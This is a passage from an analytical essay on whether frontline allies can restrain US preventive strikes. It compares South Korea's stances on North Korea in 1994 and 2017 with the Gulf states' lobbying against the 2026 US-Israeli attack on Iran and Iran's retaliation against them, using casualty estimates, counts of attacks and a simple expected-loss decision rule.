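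By October, President Kim Young-sam was calling the draft agreement the worst crisis of his presidency. He told Clinton that conservatives, middle-class voters and pro-American intellectuals who used to support him had turned against him, and he suspected that the United States was in a hurry to sign. "I do not believe North Korea," he said. He asked Clinton to hold the first press conference on the agreement so that Kim could decide later how to present his own view. In the same conversation, he said there was "no question we should prevent war on the peninsula."

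The two positions are consistent. In June Kim feared entrapment in an American war, and by August he feared abandonment through a bargain made without him. An American official noted, while preparing the secretary of state for a visit to Seoul that November, that South Koreans feared Washington would befriend the North to the South's detriment. Seoul would also have to provide about $3 billion for the agreement.

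Events partly bore out Kim's distrust of the North's promises. North Korea left the Yongbyon fuel rods unprocessed for eight years, which Ashton Carter thought had kept it from building several tens of weapons, but it secretly started a second program based on uranium. Because Kim had expected cheating from the beginning, he should have seen more benefit in bombing than Clinton did. He still opposed a strike because he thought the likely retaliation against Seoul outweighed that benefit.

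## Did South Korea have a veto over an American strike in 2017?

Unlike Kim Young-sam, who said only after leaving office that he had stopped an American attack, Moon Jae-in announced during a crisis that there could be no attack without his consent. Moon, a liberal, had become president of South Korea in May 2017. North Korea tested its first two intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that July. In August Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury," and North Korea threatened to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory in the Pacific.

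Moon had no formal veto, because no treaty or agreement gave him the right to forbid a strike. He had some leverage, because the United States would have needed South Korea's help in any war that followed. But the United States could have carried out a small strike without that help, and by the winter some officials in Washington were discussing one.

### What Moon claimed and what Washington promised

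In *Address by President Moon Jae-in on the 72nd Anniversary of Liberation*, delivered on August 15, Moon (2017) said that only South Korea "can make the decision for military action on the Korean Peninsula" and that no country could act without its consent. He stated this as a principle and cited no treaty. He added that his government and Washington both wanted a peaceful solution.

Two days later Moon said that Trump had agreed to it. VOA's *South Korea* (2017) reports that he told a press conference the Americans had promised to "fully discuss it with us and get our consent," whatever military action they had in mind. A New York Times report preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles, quotes him calling this "a firm agreement." The word "veto" seems to have come from the news agency AFP, which used it to paraphrase him in a report published by SBS as *No US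 military action against North Korea without South's approval* (2017).

Moon also made an exception. Action on the peninsula required South Korea's consent "unless it is taken outside the peninsula," he said in Stars and Stripes' *No plans to dial back joint US-South Korean war games, Dunford says* (2017), and in that case he expected only to be consulted. He probably meant action against a target outside Korea, such as shooting down a missile on its way to Guam, because he added that Washington would consult him if the action "might" raise tension between the two Koreas, and a raid on the North certainly would. If he instead meant any attack launched from outside Korea, the United States could have struck the North without his consent, since American bombers can reach it from Guam.

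General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters in Beijing that day that any action on the peninsula would be "in consultation with our allies." Stars and Stripes presented this as agreement with Moon, but an ally that promises to consult can still go ahead after hearing an objection. The American embassy in Seoul declined to comment on Moon's statements. By August 28 a senior South Korean official was also talking about consultation. *U.S. promises to consult S. Korea before any military action* (Lee, 2017) quotes the unnamed official as saying that Seoul's views would be "reflected in a significant way," which suggests that Seoul could not simply refuse.

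Trump may have told Moon more in private than Dunford said in public. But Moon also had reasons to describe a promise to consult as a promise to obtain consent. His public was frightened, and John Delury of Yonsei University told VOA that Moon did not want to reveal differences with his ally, even while Trump talked about options that were against most South Koreans' interests. By saying that Trump had already agreed to ask permission, Moon could rule out a war without seeming to quarrel with him. If Trump disagreed, he would also face the awkwardness of contradicting an ally in public.

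Moon's private requests had achieved little. His adviser Moon Chung-in said the president had asked Trump by phone to tone down his language, according to Stars and Stripes' *Nobody's looking for a war, Dunford says in Seoul*. Trump then tweeted that military solutions were "locked and loaded." *A Korean Tragedy* (2017), a hostile assessment published on the day of the Liberation Day speech, concluded that Washington took Moon for granted.

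### The treaty and the chain of command

The alliance rests on a 1953 treaty, which the Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* (updated November 2017) reprints in full. Moon's best argument comes from Article II, which obliges the allies to consult when an external armed attack threatens either of them, and to take measures "in consultation and agreement" to carry out the treaty. Scholars interviewed for the Washington Examiner's *Does Trump need permission from South Korea to attack the North?* (2017) thought Trump could not start a second Korean War by himself without breaking the treaty.

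That reading goes beyond the text. The agreement in Article II concerns what the allies do together to deter an attack, and no article expressly prevents either of them from using its own forces elsewhere. Article IV allows the United States to keep forces in and around South Korea "as determined by mutual agreement." Seoul could therefore make a reasonable case against a strike launched from a Korean airfield, but a much weaker one against a strike launched from Guam.

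In VOA's *US Experts*, two retired generals who had commanded American forces in Korea rejected Moon's claim. Burwell Bell said that the United States could strike without Korean approval if it used its own forces from Guam, Hawaii, Alaska, the mainland or ships near North Korea. James Thurman said that it needed no one's approval to defend itself if North Korea fired at Guam. David Maxwell, a retired special forces colonel, pointed to Article III, under which each ally meets an armed attack according to its own "constitutional processes," which for the United States don't include asking Seoul.

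However, Thurman and Maxwell were talking about self-defense, and bombing a missile factory to stop a future capability is different. The Congressional Research Service notes that preventive attacks are harder to justify under international law than preemptive ones. Article I of the treaty also commits both allies to refrain from force that is inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. Moon could have accused Washington of violating that commitment, but the treaty gave South Korea no way to enforce it, only the right to withdraw on a year's notice.

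The command arrangements didn't give South Korea a veto either. President Syngman Rhee put the country's forces under American command in 1950. Operational control passed in 1978 to the Combined Forces Command, a joint American and South Korean headquarters, according to 38 North's *Peace with Pyongyang* (2018). South Korea regained peacetime control of its forces in 1994, but wartime control stayed with the combined command. The allies were still arguing about transferring it in June 2026, according to The EurAsian Times. However, one analyst quoted on the military forum DefenceTalk said that existing protocols required both presidents to approve military action.

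Seoul may have had a say in what the combined command did, but a bomber crew on Guam does not take orders from that headquarters. Joint command could even make things worse for a reluctant Seoul. If North Korea answered an American raid by shelling the South, 625,000 South Korean troops would come under American command, according to Space War's *The devastating tolls of a new Korean war*, and they would be fighting a war their president had opposed.

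Moon's real leverage came from what the United States would need in the days after a strike. Official South Korean sources put American reinforcements at up to 690,000 troops, 160 naval vessels and 2,000 aircraft. At least 100,000 American citizens, and possibly as many as 500,000, were living in South Korea, and Washington would have had to evacuate many of them. Maxwell thought Washington had no duty to consult Seoul but expected it to do so for practical reasons like these. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution thought acting alone made little sense because it would put South Korea in so much danger.

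As in 1994, a threat to withhold South Korean troops would not have been credible, but Moon could threaten the future of the alliance. The Congressional Research Service warned that if South Koreans or Japanese died in large numbers in a war they saw as Washington's choice alone, the alliances could be "deeply shaken, or even abandoned." That risk would restrain a president who valued the alliances. Moon's statement was thus a political claim backed by some practical leverage, which was greatest against a large operation that required South Korea's help.

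### The "bloody nose"

A limited strike would have needed the least help from Seoul. Crisis Group reported that some American officials were proposing a "bloody nose" theory, in which a targeted attack would hurt North Korea's program or its confidence without starting a war. The theory assumed that Kim Jong-un would see that the attack was small, reason that a full counterattack would lead to his own destruction, and either do nothing or make a token response.

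Under the theory, r in the decision rule, the rise in the chance of retaliation, was close to zero. But making the attack small also reduces q, the cut in the chance that North Korea gets the weapon. The Congressional Research Service quoted a view that even strikes on the nuclear facilities would "at best" set the program back several years. An attack on one launch pad would do less. If a limited strike has a q of only 0.1, then with the illustrative figures used earlier, the distant striking power gains as long as r is below 0.5, while the frontline state gains only if r is below about 0.08. A strike could therefore be a good bet for the United States even if officials in Washington were badly wrong about Kim's restraint, but it would be a good bet for South Korea only if those officials were almost exactly right.

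The best-known critic of the idea was Victor Cha, a Georgetown professor whom the administration had picked as ambassador to Seoul. The White House withdrew his nomination after South Korea had approved him. According to a Washington Post report summarized by The Korea Times (2018), it did so after he disagreed with National Security Council officials about a limited strike.

In *Giving North Korea a ‘bloody nose’ carries a huge risk to Americans*, Cha (2018) expected North Korea to build an arsenal that could hit the American mainland, use it to blackmail Washington into abandoning its Asian allies, and sell weapons abroad. But he thought a strike would only delay the missile and nuclear programs. He also thought the case for a strike contradicted itself, because it assumed that Kim was so reckless that only an attack could deter him, but also that the attack would deter him from hitting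 back.

Nobody had good evidence that Kim would avoid a war he was sure to lose, though a defender of the strike could argue that he might gamble only with threats and tests. Stratfor's *Bloody Noses and Black Eyes* (2018) judged that outsiders knew too little about the regime to deduce how it would react. Brookings' *Why a bloody nose policy on North Korea would backfire*, written by former CIA analysts, went further and argued that any strike was likely to lead to massive casualties.

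The administration called the reports exaggerated. *An attack on North Korea would be massive — and massively stupid* (Rogin, 2018) recounted that by late February officials were saying any attack would be overwhelming rather than limited. They may have been honestly denying the "bloody nose" plan or trying to threaten Pyongyang, but their statements could not have comforted anyone in Seoul.

Cha's title mentions only the risk to Americans. He was writing for readers in Washington and may have judged that American deaths would matter more to them than Korean deaths.

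### How many people would have died?

Estimates of the deaths from North Korean retaliation ranged from a few thousand to several million. Much of the difference came from assumptions about which weapons North Korea would use.

The Congressional Research Service cited estimates of 30,000 to 300,000 dead in the first days of a purely conventional war, which it linked to a belief that North Korea could fire 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul. For nuclear war, 38 North's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017) assumed that North Korea launched 25 weapons at the two capitals and that 20, 50 or 80 percent of them detonated. *Lost Seoul?* (2025) gives by far the lowest figures. It models how quickly the allies could destroy North Korea's guns and how quickly residents could reach shelter.

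| Estimate | Scenario | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Conventional war, first days | 30,000–300,000 |
| *Lost Seoul?* | Artillery attack on Seoul during a crisis | About 2,600 |
| *Lost Seoul?* | Surprise attack by unexpectedly capable gunners | About 4,600 |
| *Lost Seoul?* | Allies bomb the artillery first | 700–1,100 |
| 38 North | Seoul and Tokyo, weapons of 15–25 kilotons | 400,000–2 million |
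| 38 North | Seoul and Tokyo, thermonuclear weapons | 1.3–3.8 million |

The figure of 10,000 rounds a minute looks much too high. North Korea has more than 21,000 artillery pieces, but most cannot reach Seoul from the North. *Lost Seoul?* estimates that about 162 long-range guns and 162 rocket launchers would be available to attack the city. The guns fire two rounds every five minutes. If every launcher fired its full load of 22 rockets within a minute, the total would be about 3,600 rounds. The launchers would then have to reload, and many would have to move, while the allies fired at them.

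Other skeptics had been less optimistic. In *Mind the gap between rhetoric and reality* (2012), Cavazos argued that the conventional balance was stable, but according to *Lost Seoul?*, his work put deaths from an artillery attack at around 30,000. RAND estimated that an hour-long barrage would kill between 6,620 and 10,680 people and injure many more. The toll depends heavily on how fast the guns are destroyed. Space War described a scenario in which counterattacks eliminate only about 1 percent of the artillery each hour, whereas *Lost Seoul?* treats modern counter-fire as decisive. South Korea's ability to hit those guns has been improving, so a model published in 2025 may understate the danger in 2017.

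The low estimates leave out much of the harm a war could do. *Lost Seoul?* counts only civilian deaths from shelling in one city, not injuries, property damage or economic effects. A 2010 RAND study cited by the Congressional Research Service put the cost of a conventional war at 60 to 70 percent of South Korea's annual output, or $800 billion to $1 trillion based on 2016 figures. If North Korea were rapidly losing its artillery, it would have more reason to use its nuclear weapons, a danger that *Lost Seoul?* stresses.

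The 38 North figures assume a near-worst case in which Kim fires his whole arsenal at the centers of two cities, with every warhead set to burst at the most destructive height. But they include only blast effects, not fallout. Even the lowest figure is higher than 38 North's count of roughly 374,000 South Korean civilians killed in the Korean War.

A "bloody nose" attack would also have given up the main advantage of striking first. In *Lost Seoul?*, deaths fall to about 1,000 or fewer only when the allies bomb the artillery before it fires. But hundreds of attacks along the border would look like the start of an invasion, and Kim would have no reason to think the strike was limited. An attack small enough that Kim might plausibly hold back would leave all his guns intact for retaliation.

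Washington's beliefs at the time about North Korea's artillery mattered more than the damage it could actually do. In August 2017 Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, said there was no military solution until somebody could show him that 10 million people in Seoul would not die in the first 30 minutes from conventional weapons. "They got us," he added. His figure is nearly 4,000 times the central estimate in *Lost Seoul?*. Still, his remark is the clearest sign that the threat to Seoul was restraining at least one person close to Trump, and he was responding to North Korean artillery, whether or not South Korea had a right to consent to a strike.

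### What the existing arsenal changed

In 1994 American planners had one site to destroy. By 2017 North Korea had an estimated 20 to 25 warheads, and that September it tested a probable thermonuclear device with a yield of 108 to 250 kilotons. The Congressional Research Service found little public information about the number or location of North Korea's weapons. Many facilities were probably underground, and the North was developing mobile missiles that would be harder to find before launch.

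A strike had therefore become less likely to work, and the worst possible retaliation had become much worse. The weapon Washington most wanted to prevent was now an ICBM with a nuclear warhead, which would threaten American cities. Dunford had said that July that he could not imagine allowing North Korea the capability to land a nuclear weapon on Denver. But North Korea could already hit Seoul with shorter-range missiles, so a strike that destroyed only the ICBMs would not have reduced the nuclear danger to Seoul.

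Seoul did stand to gain from stopping the ICBM. An American president might hesitate to defend South Korea if North Korea could destroy Denver, and this was the abandonment that Cha feared. But an attack over Seoul's objections, even if it was meant to protect the alliance in the long run, would have put it at risk immediately.

North Korea's progress toward an ICBM gave Washington a reason to hurry. The Congressional Research Service reported assessments that North Korea might be able to reach the U.S. mainland with a nuclear missile in 2018, after which a strike could bring nuclear retaliation against the United States. Until then, most of the likely retaliation would fall on Koreans and Japanese. American and South Korean interests were therefore probably furthest apart just before the missile was ready, since afterwards the United States would be exposed as well.

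The United States did not strike. *Trump-Kim deal at South Korea's expense?* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, reports that by August 2026 Trump was putting North Korea's arsenal at 57 weapons, while Seoul estimated 80 to 120. The columnist worried that Washington might now settle for managing the arsenal instead of trying to eliminate it. South Korea, which had feared that its ally would do too much about North Korea's weapons, now feared that it would do too little. Its fears had shifted the same way within a few months in 1994.

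### Was it exposure or Moon's party?

Moon might have opposed a strike simply because he was a liberal who believed in engagement with the North. His Liberation Day speech offered Pyongyang economic cooperation, family reunions and a part in the Winter Olympics, and said the South did not want the regime to collapse. As a candidate, he had said he would "say no to the Americans" if necessary, according to The New York Times' *South Korea's Leader Bluntly Warns U.S. Against Striking North*.

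In office, Moon was less accommodating toward the North than this suggests. He supported the new United Nations sanctions, said there was no need to rush into talks, and called a nuclear-armed ICBM a "red line." The New York Times noted that he had stayed closer to Washington than many had expected. The engagement policy explains the tone of his speeches and what he offered Pyongyang, but even without it he would have had every reason to fear a bombardment of Seoul.

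The main conservative opposition party, the Liberty Korea Party, called for the United States to bring tactical nuclear weapons back to South Korea. That was a demand for stronger deterrence, which people can support because they want to avoid a war. The Congressional Research Service wrote that most South Koreans opposed a strike because of the danger to Seoul, possible escalation and family ties to the North, but it cited no poll. A survey that broke the answers down by party would be better evidence, especially if it asked about an American attack that Seoul had not approved. If conservative voters had favored such an attack by a wide margin, Moon's party would explain much more of his opposition to a strike.

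Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, by contrast, told the United Nations in September 2017 that he supported the American position that all options were on the table, and he called for pressure rather than dialogue. Japan was also in range of North Korea's missiles, some of which had flown over it, and greater Tokyo's 38 million people were within reach of the warheads in the 38 North scenarios. But the artillery that could hit Seoul had a maximum range of about 60 kilometers, so Japan had to fear only the missiles, and it was buying a new system to shoot them down. Under the decision rule, Japan's smaller expected losses should have made it somewhat more willing than South Korea to accept a strike.

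Abe's statement is weak evidence that he wanted a strike. A government may endorse a threat in the hope that it will make sanctions work, and Moon himself excused Trump's language as a way to pressure Pyongyang. Abe was also a conservative, so he differed from Moon in both politics and exposure to retaliation, and comparing them cannot show which mattered more. Kim Young-sam is a better comparison because he governed from the same exposed capital as Moon but led a conservative party and distrusted North Korea's promises, and he also opposed a strike.

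## Why did the Gulf states oppose an attack on Iran in 2026, and what happened when it came?

Neither Korean crisis ended in an attack, so nobody learned whether North Korea would have shelled Seoul. But when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran retaliated within days by firing on all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. In January, three of the six had reportedly lobbied Washington against an attack, and GCC governments had said repeatedly that no one could use their territory for one.

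The Gulf states had been right to expect retaliation. It killed far fewer people than the forecasts for Korea might suggest, but it closed airports, choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and wrecked part of the world's largest gas plant. All six states were hit even though they had refused to take part in the attack, but Oman suffered much less than the rest.

### A warning at Al Udeid

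On June 22, 2025, near the end of a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The B-2 bombers had flown from Missouri, which Iran could not hit. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Trump said that Iran had given notice and that defenses had shot down 13 of its 14 missiles. The attack killed no one, and a ceasefire soon followed.

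Qatar had not launched the raid and had spent years carrying messages between Tehran and Washington. The attack suggested that the rise in the chance of retaliation, r in the decision rule, was close to 1 for any state that hosted American forces, wherever the bombers came from.

Iran's 2025 attack was a less reliable guide to C, the loss that retaliation would cause. Iran fired a single salvo at a military base after giving warning, and it could be this restrained because its government had survived the war. It would have less reason to hold back if a later attack tried to bring that government down. A Gulf ruler who concluded from the 2025 salvo that Iran's retaliation was mostly for show could therefore have underestimated C.

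### What the Gulf states told Washington and Tehran

In January 2026 the United States threatened Iran over its killing of protesters, not its nuclear program. Protests over the falling currency had begun in Tehran in late December and spread to other cities. On January 13 Trump urged the demonstrators to stay in the streets and wrote that help was on its way, according to TRT World's *Gulf states warn US intervention in Iran could destabilise the region* (2026). The White House had told Gulf governments to prepare for possible action. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman responded by privately lobbying against it, TRT World reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

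A Gulf official gave Reuters a fuller account, published in The Algemeiner as *Four Arab States Urged Against US-Iran Escalation, Official Says*. The official added Egypt to the list and said the four states had spent 48 hours in intense diplomacy with both sides. They told Washington that an attack would harm the region's security and economy and ultimately hurt the United States too. They warned Tehran that hitting American facilities in the Gulf would damage Iran's relations with other countries in the region. The official spoke anonymously, and none of the four governments immediately commented.

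Saudi Arabia went further and told Iran that it would stay out of any attack. On January 14, a source close to the Saudi military told the news agency AFP that Riyadh "will not be part of any military action" and would not let its territory or airspace be used to attack Iran. In the same report, carried by L'Orient Today as *Saudi Arabia tells Iran its land, airspace won't be used in strike*, a second source close to the government confirmed that Tehran had received the message. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman repeated the promise to Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, on January 27, and this time the Saudi state news agency announced it, according to Dawn's *Saudi Arabia won’t allow airspace to be used for military action* (2026).

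The UAE reportedly took no part in the lobbying. All Israel News' *Saudi Arabia, Qatar & Oman said to lobby US against Iran strikes* suggests that the UAE had different priorities because it worked closely with Israel and had taken a hard line against Iran's armed allies, such as the Houthis in Yemen. That explanation is the outlet's own, and an Emirati minister quoted in the same article gave a reason for caution, which was that the UAE was Iran's second-largest trading partner. The UAE also did not want to join an attack, and on January 26, a day before the Saudi crown prince's call, its foreign ministry ruled out the use of Emirati territory for one, according to The Washington Times (2026).

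The UAE's conduct fits several explanations. Its rulers may have wanted Iran weakened but hoped to free-ride on others' fighting. They may have dreaded a war but feared angering Trump. Or they may have been free-riding on Saudi lobbying, since if the Saudis had restrained Trump, Dubai would have been protected without hurting Abu Dhabi's standing in Washington. The UAE may also have made its case separately. The ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked whether it had engaged in any diplomacy of its own.

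On January 15 Trump signaled that he had decided against an attack for now, and said that the killings in Iran were easing. Some reports credited Gulf governments with his decision. Riyadh denied this, according to The Week's *Saudi Arabia’s promise to Iran amid US attack threat* (2026), whereas Kim Young-sam had claimed such credit for himself. The denial is weak evidence, because Saudi Arabia had good reason not to look as though it had overruled Trump or rescued Iran's rulers. But Trump also kept moving forces to the region. If he was waiting for them to arrive, the lobbying may not have delayed the attack at all, and at best it delayed it by about six weeks.

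Closing airspace did not remove the threat either. Iraq had also closed its airspace to an attack, and Annahar's *UAE and Saudi will not allow Trump to use airspace* (2026) judged that the refusals by Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the UAE complicated an attack but left Washington many options.

The January lobbying shows very little about how the Gulf states weighed an Iranian bomb against the risk of war. An attack to punish Iran for killing protesters might have done nothing to its nuclear program, in which case q, the reduction in the chance of a bomb, would have been near zero. The decision rule then predicts that any state expecting retaliation will oppose the attack, however much it fears the bomb.

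### Missiles, oil and a collapsing neighbor

The Gulf governments feared that Iran might fire at American bases on their soil or at the oil and gas installations that supported their economies. They also feared attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply passed. Saudi Arabia was particularly anxious to avoid disorder because Vision 2030, its program to reduce its dependence on oil, required regional calm.

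The Gulf states also feared what would happen if Iran's government fell. Chatham House's *Why are Middle Eastern governments lobbying against a US attack on Iran?* (2026), published nine days before the war, argued that Iran had no credible, organized opposition to take over. The regime and the state were so intertwined that both might collapse, or a more militarized regime might emerge. Many of Iran's ethnic minorities are concentrated in particular areas, so the country could also break apart. Its neighbors would then face refugees and new armed groups on a larger scale than after the wars in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Michael Ratney, a former American ambassador quoted by TRT World, said that Gulf leaders had "no love for the Iranian regime" but were very averse to instability.

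The decision rule leaves out the risk that an attack causes Iran to collapse, which could happen even if Iran were unable to retaliate. The well-defended frontline state in the earlier table favored a strike by 40 to 35. If the strike also raised the chance of a collapse by 0.1, and a collapse meant a loss of 200 for that state, its expected loss would rise by 20, to 55, and it would oppose the strike. Better missile defenses wouldn't reduce that added loss.

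Chatham House argued that Gulf leaders had also changed their minds about who threatened them. Iran's network of allies had menaced them between 2003 and 2023. Since then, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Assad government in Syria had fallen, and the war of June 2025 had weakened Iran. Israel had also bombed Doha that September, so Iran and Israel had both attacked Qatar within three months. Many in the region believed that Iran's defeat would leave Israel free to reshape the Middle East as it liked.

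The same analysis found that regional governments did not want Iran to have nuclear weapons but did not expect it to get them soon. This limits the benefit they could expect from a strike, because q can't be larger than the chance that Iran would otherwise have built the bomb. A government that puts that chance at 0.2 would gain at most 0.2 × 100 = 20 from a perfect strike, compared with an expected loss of 60 in the base case.

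Saudi Arabia's messages to Tehran are the best evidence that fear of retaliation was a major reason for the opposition. The Saudis assured Iran that their airspace was closed, which makes sense as an attempt to stay off Iran's list of targets. A government worried only about refugees or Israeli power would have had no reason to give that assurance. The joint warning to Tehran about attacks on American facilities had the same purpose.

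But Saudi Arabia's rulers urged Washington to attack Iran in 2008, when Iranian missiles could already hit the kingdom, so fear of retaliation alone doesn't explain why their position changed. Chatham House's argument explains it better, since Iran's neighbors had less to gain from an attack once Iran was weaker. The expected harm from retaliation had probably grown too. Saudi Arabia now had Vision 2030 and a 2023 détente with Iran to protect, and Iran had shown by attacking Al Udeid that it was willing to fire at a Gulf state.

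### The attack on February 28

Oman was mediating between the United States and Iran in Geneva when the war began. On February 26, its foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, reported "significant progress", according to Cengiz, Battaloglu and Al Qawasmi in *The U.S./Israel War against Iran and its Implications on GCC Security*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days later.

The war targeted much more than Iran's nuclear program. The campaign killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Israel later bombed a gas field. Before the war, the dispute with Iran already covered its missiles and armed allies as well as its nuclear work. A Gulf ruler who would have welcomed a quick raid on a uranium plant could still have opposed this war, so the case is much better evidence about the fear of retaliation than about attitudes to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

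There is also less evidence of the Gulf states' views in the final weeks than in January. Chatham House described Saudi Arabia in mid-February as an advocate of de-escalation, and Oman and Qatar were still trying to mediate. These were largely public positions, which may differ from those the governments took in private.

Iran began firing at its Arab neighbors less than three hours after the attack. It said it was aiming only at bases the United States had used to launch or support attacks. The main targets on the first day included such bases: Al Dhafra in the UAE, Al Udeid in Qatar, Ali al Salem in Kuwait and the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. But a drone also hit Kuwait's airport, another severely damaged an apartment tower in Bahrain's capital, and a third reportedly hit a luxury hotel in Dubai, according to Long War Journal's *Iran expands retaliation for US-Israel campaign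 across Arab states (February 28–March 2)* (2026). By the end of March 1, Iran had fired 706 missiles and drones at the UAE alone.

Iran fired far more at the Gulf states than at Israel, which had attacked it. Al Arabiya's *Tally shows Iran has launched far more missiles, drones at Gulf* (2026) counted 4,911 missiles and drones fired at the Gulf by March 21, against 850 at Israel. Al Arabiya is Saudi-owned and had an interest in making this point. Drones make up most of the difference, but almost four in five of the missiles were also fired at the Gulf.

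The United States and Iran announced a ceasefire on April 7. Global Village Space's *Iran targeted 7 Arab countries with 6,413 missiles, drones* reprints a count by the Turkish news agency Anadolu that runs to April 9. The table compares Anadolu's count with two others, one from Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states* and one from the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, reported in Kurdistan24's *Iran Launches Over 7,000 Attacks on Gulf States Since February, Report Says*. All figures combine missiles and drones and exclude two Iranian aircraft sent against Qatar.

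| State | Global Village Space, to April 9 | Long War Journal, to the ceasefire | Kurdistan24, to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2,819 | 2,819 | 2,846 |
| Kuwait | 1,217 | 1,221 | 1,194 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,020 | 680 | 1,234 |
| Bahrain | 709 | 717 | 700 |
| Qatar | 338 | 265 | 737 |
| Jordan | 291 | 291 | – |
| Oman | 19 | – | 26 |

The counts agree closely for the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain but are much less certain for Saudi Arabia and Qatar. (The last column adds up to 6,737, but Asharq Al-Awsat's total is 7,028. The difference of 291 equals Jordan's count, so the total probably includes Jordan.) CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* cautions that the interceptions reported by Gulf governments may include some by American forces.

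Some of the attacks in the table came from outside Iran. Cengiz and colleagues cite reports that up to half of the nearly 1,000 drones sent against Saudi Arabia came from Iraq, where Iran has armed allies. Anadolu also counted 141 missiles and drones on the first day of the ceasefire, but Iran denied launching anything after the ceasefire began.

### What the retaliation cost

By June 3, attacks by Iran and its allies had killed about 28 civilians across the six GCC states, according to Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026). American and Israeli air strikes had killed at least 2,362 civilians in Iran, according to official figures. Deaths in individual Gulf states are harder to compare because the counts stop at different dates and some include soldiers. Khaleej Times' *صمود خليجي في وجه العاصفة* gives official figures for the first week.

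| State | Reported deaths from attacks | Source for deaths | Some of the facilities hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 13 by April 9 | Cengiz and colleagues | Dubai and Abu Dhabi airports, Jebel Ali port, Ruwais refinery |
| Kuwait | 3 by March 6, plus 6 American soldiers | Khaleej Times | Airport, two refineries, desalination plants |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 in one attack on March 8 | Amnesty International | Ras Tanura refinery, East-West oil pipeline, Prince Sultan Air Base |
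| Bahrain | 1 in one attack on March 2 | Amnesty International | Bapco refinery, airport, two ports |
| Qatar | None by March 7 | Khaleej Times | Ras Laffan gas plant, Al Udeid |
| Oman | 2 in one attack on March 13 | Cengiz and colleagues | Ports of Duqm and Salalah |

In an assessment that March, Human Rights Watch counted 11 civilians dead and 268 injured, most of them migrants, according to Daily FT's *Iran’s strikes across the Gulf unlawful, endanger civilians*. The man killed in Bahrain was a Bangladeshi shipyard employee. The three killed in Saudi Arabia were cleaners in a labor camp about 15 kilometers from Prince Sultan Air Base, which was probably the intended target. The true toll may be higher, since Gulf governments restricted information and arrested more than 1,000 people for comments or posts about the war.

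Air defenses are the main reason the toll was so low. The UAE said in the first week that it was intercepting about 94 percent of incoming fire, and Qatar later claimed over 90 percent. Those rates might not have lasted if the war had gone on, because by late March the Gulf states had probably used up most of their interceptor missiles.

Air defenses protected people better than they protected the economy. Reuters found at least 135 strikes on 84 infrastructure facilities in seven countries, according to The Yeshiva World's *IRAN STRIKE CAMPAIGN*. The targets included equipment at airports, oil terminals, gas plants and pipelines. A single drone can shut an airport for hours or a refinery for days even if it injures nobody.

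Qatar suffered the most lasting damage. It stopped producing liquefied natural gas on March 2 after drones attacked its plants at Ras Laffan and Mesaieed, which produced about a fifth of the world's supply. After a larger attack on Ras Laffan on March 18, the energy minister, Saad Al Kaabi, said about 17 percent of the facility had been destroyed. Repairs could take up to five years. Kaabi also said he had warned of the dangers of provoking Iran.

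Disruptions elsewhere were mostly shorter. Saudi Arabia closed the Ras Tanura refinery, then restarted it on March 13. In the UAE, drones started a fire at the Ruwais refinery, the largest in the Middle East. Damage to an Emirati aluminum plant could take a year to repair. Kuwait's airport lost radar systems and fuel storage. Saudi airports stayed open, and travelers stranded in Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain used them to get home.

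The closure of Hormuz hurt even installations that Iran had not hit, because their products could not leave the Gulf. Iran and its allies also attacked routes that avoid the strait: the East-West pipeline, which carries Saudi oil to the Red Sea, and the ports of Fujairah in the UAE and Salalah in Oman. A bypass lowers C only if it keeps working during a war, so these routes gave less protection than their owners had paid for.

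### Did staying out of the war give any protection?

Saudi Arabia kept trying to convince Iran of its neutrality after the war began. In early March its officials were telling the Iranian ambassador almost every day that no one was using the kingdom's territory to attack Iran, according to Fortune (2026). They also warned that Saudi Arabia might have to retaliate if Iran's attacks went on. On March 7 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, apologized to neighboring countries and promised to stop attacking them as long as no attacks on Iran came from their territory, but the Iranian attacks continued.

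Iran could not easily check such promises. American forces remained in the Gulf states throughout the war. Iran's March 27 strike on Prince Sultan Air Base wounded 12 American troops and damaged at least two refueling aircraft. The aircraft may have had nothing to do with the raids on Iran, but an Iranian commander had no way to be sure, and a tanker can support an attack without dropping a bomb. An opinion article in The New Arab argued that Iran had treated every American base in the region as a legitimate target and its host as an extension of American power.

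Neutrality also gave the Gulf states little protection if Iran was holding them hostage, because threatening Dubai gave Iran the same leverage whether or not American aircraft had taken off from the UAE.

Oman was a partial exception. It received about 20 drones, or 0.3 percent of the missiles and drones in Anadolu's count. It had mediated between the two sides and, unlike the other five Gulf states, had no large American base, although American ships used its ports. During the war it called for an end to the attacks on Gulf states but blamed the United States and Israel for starting the conflict. Dawn reported that Oman was one of the few states at the UN Human Rights Council to acknowledge that the American and Israeli attacks had come first.

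Oman was still attacked despite its friendship with Iran, though it is not certain that Iran was responsible. Drones hit fuel storage at Duqm on March 3 and at Salalah a week later, and killed two people in Sohar on March 13. Iran denied responsibility for the second Salalah attack. Cengiz and colleagues connect the attacks on Omani ports, which could help other countries escape the blockade, with the wider campaign against routes around Hormuz.

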